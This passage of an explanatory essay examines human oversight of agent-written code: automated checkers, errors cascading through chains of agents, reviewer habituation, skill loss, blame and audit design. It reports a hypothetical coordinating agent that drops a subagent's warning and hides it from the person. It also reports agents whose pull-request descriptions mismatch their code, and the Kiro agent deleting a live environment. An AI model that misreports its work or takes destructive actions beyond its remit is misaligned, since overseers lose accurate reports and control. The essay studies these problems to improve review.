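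The targeted links seem to matter. When Yuan and colleagues removed them in a simulated test with GPT-5.4, the share of correct programs fell from 91.9% to 72.3%. So the translation alone doesn't explain the gain, and the experiment doesn't show that people would catch more faults just by reading English instead of Python.

The method also takes a lot of a person's time. With GPT-5.4, it produced about nine questions on an ordinary task and 86 on a complex financial one, or roughly one for every four lines of code. Answering those 86 at a minute each would take nearly an hour and a half. More than half of the questions led to a change in the code, so a team couldn't simply drop them to shorten the report.

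### How an early error reaches the final report

Several agents often work in sequence to produce a condensed report, and each may see only what the previous one wrote. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives an example from finance where the first agent states a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. If the company's revenue were $100 billion, the next agent would calculate a gross margin of 28.8% instead of 36.9%. If the final report includes only the margin, the reader has no cost figure to check against the company's accounts.

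*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes how later agents may soften or correct a false claim instead of repeating or amplifying it. The spread of errors is difficult to measure because an agent has to repeat an error to report it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that a model scoring a team of travel-planning agents had counted such reports as new errors. Some published estimates of how fast errors spread may therefore be too high.

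In code review, an early error can also remove a correct finding. Suppose one subagent warns that the payment code can charge a customer twice. Another misreads the payment company's documentation and reports that the service ignores all repeated payments, when it ignores only those with the same number. The coordinating agent accepts the report, drops the warning and sends the person a note about a variable name, leaving them no way to know that there was a warning.

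The error may begin before the first checker runs. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) is about agents' descriptions that don't match the code they submit. A summary based on such a description will repeat its errors, which is a good reason to generate summaries from the diff, as ARCTIC does.

Recording the source of each claim makes these errors easier to trace. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reviews research and case records and similarly concludes that errors in a chain of agents tend to spread to later work, but can stay local if the system records where information came from. In the payment example, the report could list the dismissed warning with the line of documentation that supposedly answered it. Someone who knew how the service worked could then spot the mistake quickly.

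### What to show the reviewer, and when

The best-supported rule, suggested by Meta's randomised trials, is to show proposed fixes to the author and hide them from the reviewer until the reviewer asks. This probably applies to other optional material too, since people feel obliged to check whatever is in front of them.

Teams should also tell the checker which kinds of problem to look for. Meta found that 31% of its older tool's comments were about best practices and only 2% were about security. Among human comments that led to a change, 7% were about best practices and 19% about security. Tufano and colleagues saw the same tendency towards minor issues. Filtering out minor comments leaves the reader less to get through before reaching the serious faults, though it won't make the checker find more of them.

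The order of files also affects whether reviewers find bugs. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed the same files in different orders and were more likely to find a bug in a file that came early. A review tool could therefore put the riskiest files first, even if its estimate is rough.

Warning people to be careful is unlikely to be enough. *Helpful or Harmful?* describes a study by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had altered to recommend MD5, an insecure method of protecting data. Warnings didn't overcome people's reliance on the chatbot.

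Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the machine's review only after the person has finished their own, so that it doesn't steer where they look. This makes sense, because people working alone covered more of the code, and the machine's review could then add what they had missed. But the researchers didn't test that order, and it would take more time. It also isn't practical for a change of several thousand lines that nobody will read in full. For a change that large, the reviewer could read just the riskiest files before opening the machine's review.

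## What is lost when people step back

More than half of the agent-written changes that open-source projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for human-written changes. These figures come from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which examined the pull request histories of 2,860 GitHub projects and what practitioners write about review.

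The percentages pool every project's changes, so busy projects count for more. If each project counts equally, over the whole period, agents' changes went unreviewed slightly more often than human ones. The larger difference is in who reviewed the rest:

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only its author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
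| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human changes. If that person counts as the author and the agent as a tool, the figure for agents' changes drops to 25.4%. The first count makes some sense for finding faults, because the person didn't write the code. But only the lower figure matters for spreading knowledge of the code to a second person.

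Projects also skip review of agents' changes more often for some types of change than others. Among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, as did 41% of refactors (changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share was 8% to 14% for every type. Projects seem to be judging which changes are risky. A bad test rarely breaks a product directly, but it can let later faults through, and a team that reads less code depends more on its tests.

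### Why merge rates don't measure safety

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared agents' pull requests by who had commented on them. Of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers, 45% merged, compared with 68% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. They conclude that review agents can't replace people, and they partly blame noisy comments for the lower merge rate under automated review.

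The comparison can't show that either the lack of a human reviewer or noisy automated comments kept pull requests from being merged. A pull request may get only automated comments because no person cares about it, which would also explain why it wasn't merged. By a keyword count, 59 of the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that closed without merging had few comments about anything important. But Chowdhury and colleagues didn't make the same count for the ones that merged, which may have been just as noisy.

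A merge rate measures how often changes are accepted, not how the code behaves afterwards. Suppose two teams each receive 100 changes, 20 of them faulty. The first merges 68 changes, including 10 faulty ones, and the second merges 45, including 9 faulty ones. Of the changes the second team merged, 20% are faulty, compared with about 15% for the first, even though the second team's lower merge rate makes it look stricter.

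The reasons behind the decisions are often missing too. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected agent pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no feedback round or reviewer correction, which could mean that the code was good or that nobody looked at it closely. To measure safety, a project would have to count the faults that surface after merging and assess how much harm they do.

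### Treating a clean review as a guarantee

Automation bias is likely to be worst when a checker reports nothing, because the person then has no claim to investigate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, where operators watched automatic equipment and took over if it failed. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring equipment properly once it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers may likewise click "approve" on a long series of clean reports without taking in what they approve.

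An unchecked mistake can also affect later steps. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a small interface change to the wrong issue. If the code's author accepts the link without checking it, other agents summarise the change in terms of the wrong purpose and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

The most relevant data come from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people as they reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and the share requesting changes halved. People also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient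 about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, the number of comments doesn't measure how closely someone inspected the code, because a careful reader also comments less on better code. Yu and colleagues couldn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, and they accept that more approval would be reasonable if it had.

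Their finding is also compatible with the rise in review coverage on GitHub, since more changes may get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. However, neither study tests the effect of a clean machine review. To test that, researchers would have to show people the same faulty change with a clean review and without any review. Neither OpenAI's experiments with CriticGPT nor the trial by Tufano and colleagues did this.

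A clean review is evidence that a change is sound, so it may be sensible for human reviewers to relax after one. If 20 of 100 changes are faulty and a person who reads them all catches half of the faulty ones, ten get through. A checker that catches 70% lets only six through, even if the person approves every change it passes without reading it. But if the checker shares the writing model's blind spots and catches only 35%, 13 get through, more than if the person had read every change alone.

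If the person keeps reading, and the person and the checker miss faults independently, an average of 3 faults get through with the better checker and 6.5 with the worse one. The harm from automation bias therefore depends on how many of this writer's faults the checker finds. A team that doesn't know this number can't tell whether its reviewers are relaxing too much.

### Losing the skill to take over

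Bainbridge also argued that people lose the abilities they need to step in. Physical skills deteriorate without use. People recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it, and they gain it by trying things and seeing whether they work. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they then need more skill than average.

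Bainbridge wrote about process control and flight decks, and relied mostly on argument, but her worry also applies to code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* quotes a practitioner who asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?"

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two exercises and then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and didn't finish the exercises significantly faster. The paper reports the gap in scores as 17%, and PPC Land, a trade news site, gives average scores of 50% and 67%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27.

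The gap between people with and without the assistant was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the assistant got better at debugging because they ran into more errors. These results are mildly reassuring about people's ability to read a diff, but less so about their ability to fix a program that has failed.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

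| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

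These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment measured how much people learned about an unfamiliar library in roughly an hour, not whether experienced engineers forget what they know. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does because using an agent takes less thought, but they didn't test an agent.

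Other trials have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance harmed later unaided performance, especially among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

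People seem to lose skills when they ask AI for finished answers, though using AI doesn't have to have this effect. The condensed report could carry the same risk, because it gives the reader a finished judgement. A reader who reproduces the fault before accepting the report at least gets some practice at debugging.

### Losing shared knowledge of the system

An engineer may keep every general skill and still not know how the company's program works. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they made predictions and decisions about the plant that they couldn't have made by glancing at the instruments. An engineer called in during an outage needs a similar understanding of the program, and can't build it quickly from a codebase that nobody has been reading.

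Practitioners often call the gap between the code a team has and the code its members understand "comprehension debt". *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* uses a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to build a theory of how this debt grows. One cause is hurried reviews, and another is that nobody may ever have known why an agent wrote the code as it did. The theory also predicts that reviewing only intent and architecture adds to the debt, even when people review attentively. This would be a particular problem for condensed reports, because a good report could help someone make the right decision about a change and still teach them little about the program.

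The theory organises what people believe, and its authors say they haven't confirmed any of its relationships. In the GitHub records, only a quarter of agents' changes involved a person other than the one who started the agent. This meant fewer chances to share knowledge, but the records can't show what anyone understood.

Some reviewers also report teaching less. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked how communication differs when a model wrote the code. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer, 54 described a shift away from mentoring towards blunter, more transactional comments. That is reasonable when the submitter has pasted in a model's output and won't learn from the comment, but a junior engineer who submits mostly agent-written code may miss the education that review used to provide.

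People never understood all of a large program, and a model can explain unfamiliar code on demand. During an outage, that may well be quicker than finding the colleague who wrote the code. But a model can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, such as a promise to one customer that makes an odd-looking rule necessary. Teams can reduce this loss by writing down such reasons, and by having someone other than the agent's operator read the parts of the system that the team would have to repair in a hurry.

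### Responsibility without control

A company that stops reading most of its code can still require a named person to approve each change. This requirement may only settle in advance who takes the blame, even though it looks like oversight.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

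One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, relying on misleading readings, shut off pumps that would have helped. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission called for better control-room design, but it also said the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish argues that blaming the operators drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and put off maintenance, though she doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse.

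In code review, the equivalent would be an engineer who has ten minutes to approve a 3,000-line change that comes with a clean report. If the change later leaks customers' data, the record will show that the engineer approved it, but not that nobody could have found the fault in ten minutes.

Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey mostly want whoever submits a change to be responsible for it. When asked what extra conditions they set before reviewing AI-written work, 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32.2% wanted an explicit statement of ownership. The researchers use "reviewability debt" to mean the work that falls on reviewers when generated code arrives without a rationale, adequate checks or an owner.

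Holding the submitter responsible is fairer than blaming the approver, because the submitter decides what to submit and can test it or split it up first. This works less well if the submitter only started the agent and understands the code no better than the reviewer does. An ownership statement takes seconds to write, and a model can write it.

There is still a good argument for making a named person responsible for the code. A team needs to know who will repair a fault, and practitioners claim that people check code more carefully when they can't blame the AI for it. That claim is only opinion so far, and extra care helps only if the person can act on it. An approver needs enough time, a way to run the code, and permission to refuse a change without proving it faulty. If the approver has none of these, responsibility should lie with whoever designed the process.

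### What recent incidents establish

Public accounts of incidents seldom show what part review played. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) relays one of the clearer cases. While refactoring a program, a model moved a block of code from one file to another and changed `break` to `continue` in the process. This turned an error-logging step into an infinite loop, which crashed the system.

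An invented example shows how such a small change can do this:

```python
while True:
    try:
        record = fetch_next()
    except ConnectionError:
        log("could not fetch record")
        continue   # originally: break
    process(record)
```

With `break`, the program logs the error and leaves the loop. With `continue`, it tries again immediately, and it keeps failing and logging the error as long as the connection is down.

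The immediate cause is clear, but it is less clear that the review was cursory. A person had apparently checked the refactoring, since a reader commenting under Schneier's post was surprised that the team had relied on a manual code review. A diff often shows moved code as lines removed from one file and added to another, and a reviewer who expects the lines to be identical can easily miss one different word. An automatic comparison of the two blocks would have found the difference. The incident is better evidence for adding an automatic check than for asking people to read more.

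The cause of a larger incident at Amazon is disputed. According to a timeline by the security vendor Invicti, a change made with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, reportedly took down a cost-tracking service in mainland China for 13 hours in December 2025. Kiro had deleted and recreated an environment, the setup in which a program runs. After the Financial Times reported the incident, Amazon blamed user error and misconfigured access controls, not AI.

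Both accounts could be right, since an agent can do this kind of damage only if someone has given it permission to delete things. Either way, the problem was what the agent could do to a live system, and reading a diff more closely might not have prevented it. Amazon's shopping site also went down for about six hours in March 2026 after what the company described as an erroneous software deployment. That description doesn't establish whether a model wrote the code. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's remark can't establish how common this is at Amazon, or that it caused any of the outages.

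### Choosing which changes people read

If people can't read everything, a team has to choose what they read. The obvious way is to choose by how serious the consequences of a change could be, as Anthropic does when it requires more people to approve a riskier change. Reviewers already take risk into account. When Rahman and colleagues asked about AI-written changes that had passed their automatic tests, 73.6% of respondents were likely to accept a low-risk cleanup without further explanation, but only 5.4% would accept a change to security-sensitive code.

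Routing can also account for checkers' weaknesses. Yang and colleagues intended their benchmark to inform decisions about human oversight, and its results suggest that people should review larger changes and those that may affect code outside the diff.

The weakness of routing is that a person or model has to recognise a dangerous change before anyone has read it. The refactor that Schneier describes would probably have counted as routine. Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem wary of AI-generated refactors. When a refactor was described as leaving the program's behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were likely to accept it without explanation if a human wrote it, but only 19.7% if AI did. This was the largest gap for any type of change. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true effect of authorship may be smaller.

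Random audits can reveal what routing misses. The team picks a few merged changes at random, including ones no person read, and gives someone enough time to study each in full and run it. Suppose auditors examine 60 changes and find no serious fault. If 5% of all changes had one, this would happen less than one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably below 5%. If the auditors catch only half of serious faults, that limit rises to about 10%.

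Audits are much better at measuring faults than at stopping them. If ten of a team's changes contain a serious fault and the team audits a random 5% of all its changes, there is about a 60% chance that it will miss all ten. But audits also give engineers regular practice and teach them about parts of the code they would otherwise never read. Bainbridge similarly recommended letting operators of industrial plants run the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

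Yu and colleagues suggest aiming some audits at reviewers who have approved many changes in a row. But a long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful reviewer who finds 95% of changes acceptable has about a 36% chance of approving all of the next 20. They also suggest rotating reviewers, which would spread knowledge of the system among more people but leave each person less familiar with any part of it.

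Neither routing nor auditing measures how attentive reviewers are from day to day. A team could do so by planting faults in some of the changes reviewers receive and counting how many they catch. If a reviewer approves a planted fault, the tool must stop it from merging and should tell the reviewer afterwards what they missed.

The measurements would be rough. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted faults has a measured recall of 60%, but their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Reviewing 20 faulty changes also takes a good deal of one person's time, so it makes more sense to measure a whole team than to rank its members. Reviewers who know that faults are coming may also look harder than usual, which would inflate the results.

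Bainbridge knew of proposals to keep operators alert by giving them more events to notice, but warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added work. Code reviewers who expect planted faults might similarly redo the checker's work on every change, losing the time the checker was supposed to save. A team could limit this by planting only a few faults, telling reviewers about the practice in advance, and keeping the planted faults out of the checker's record of mistakes.
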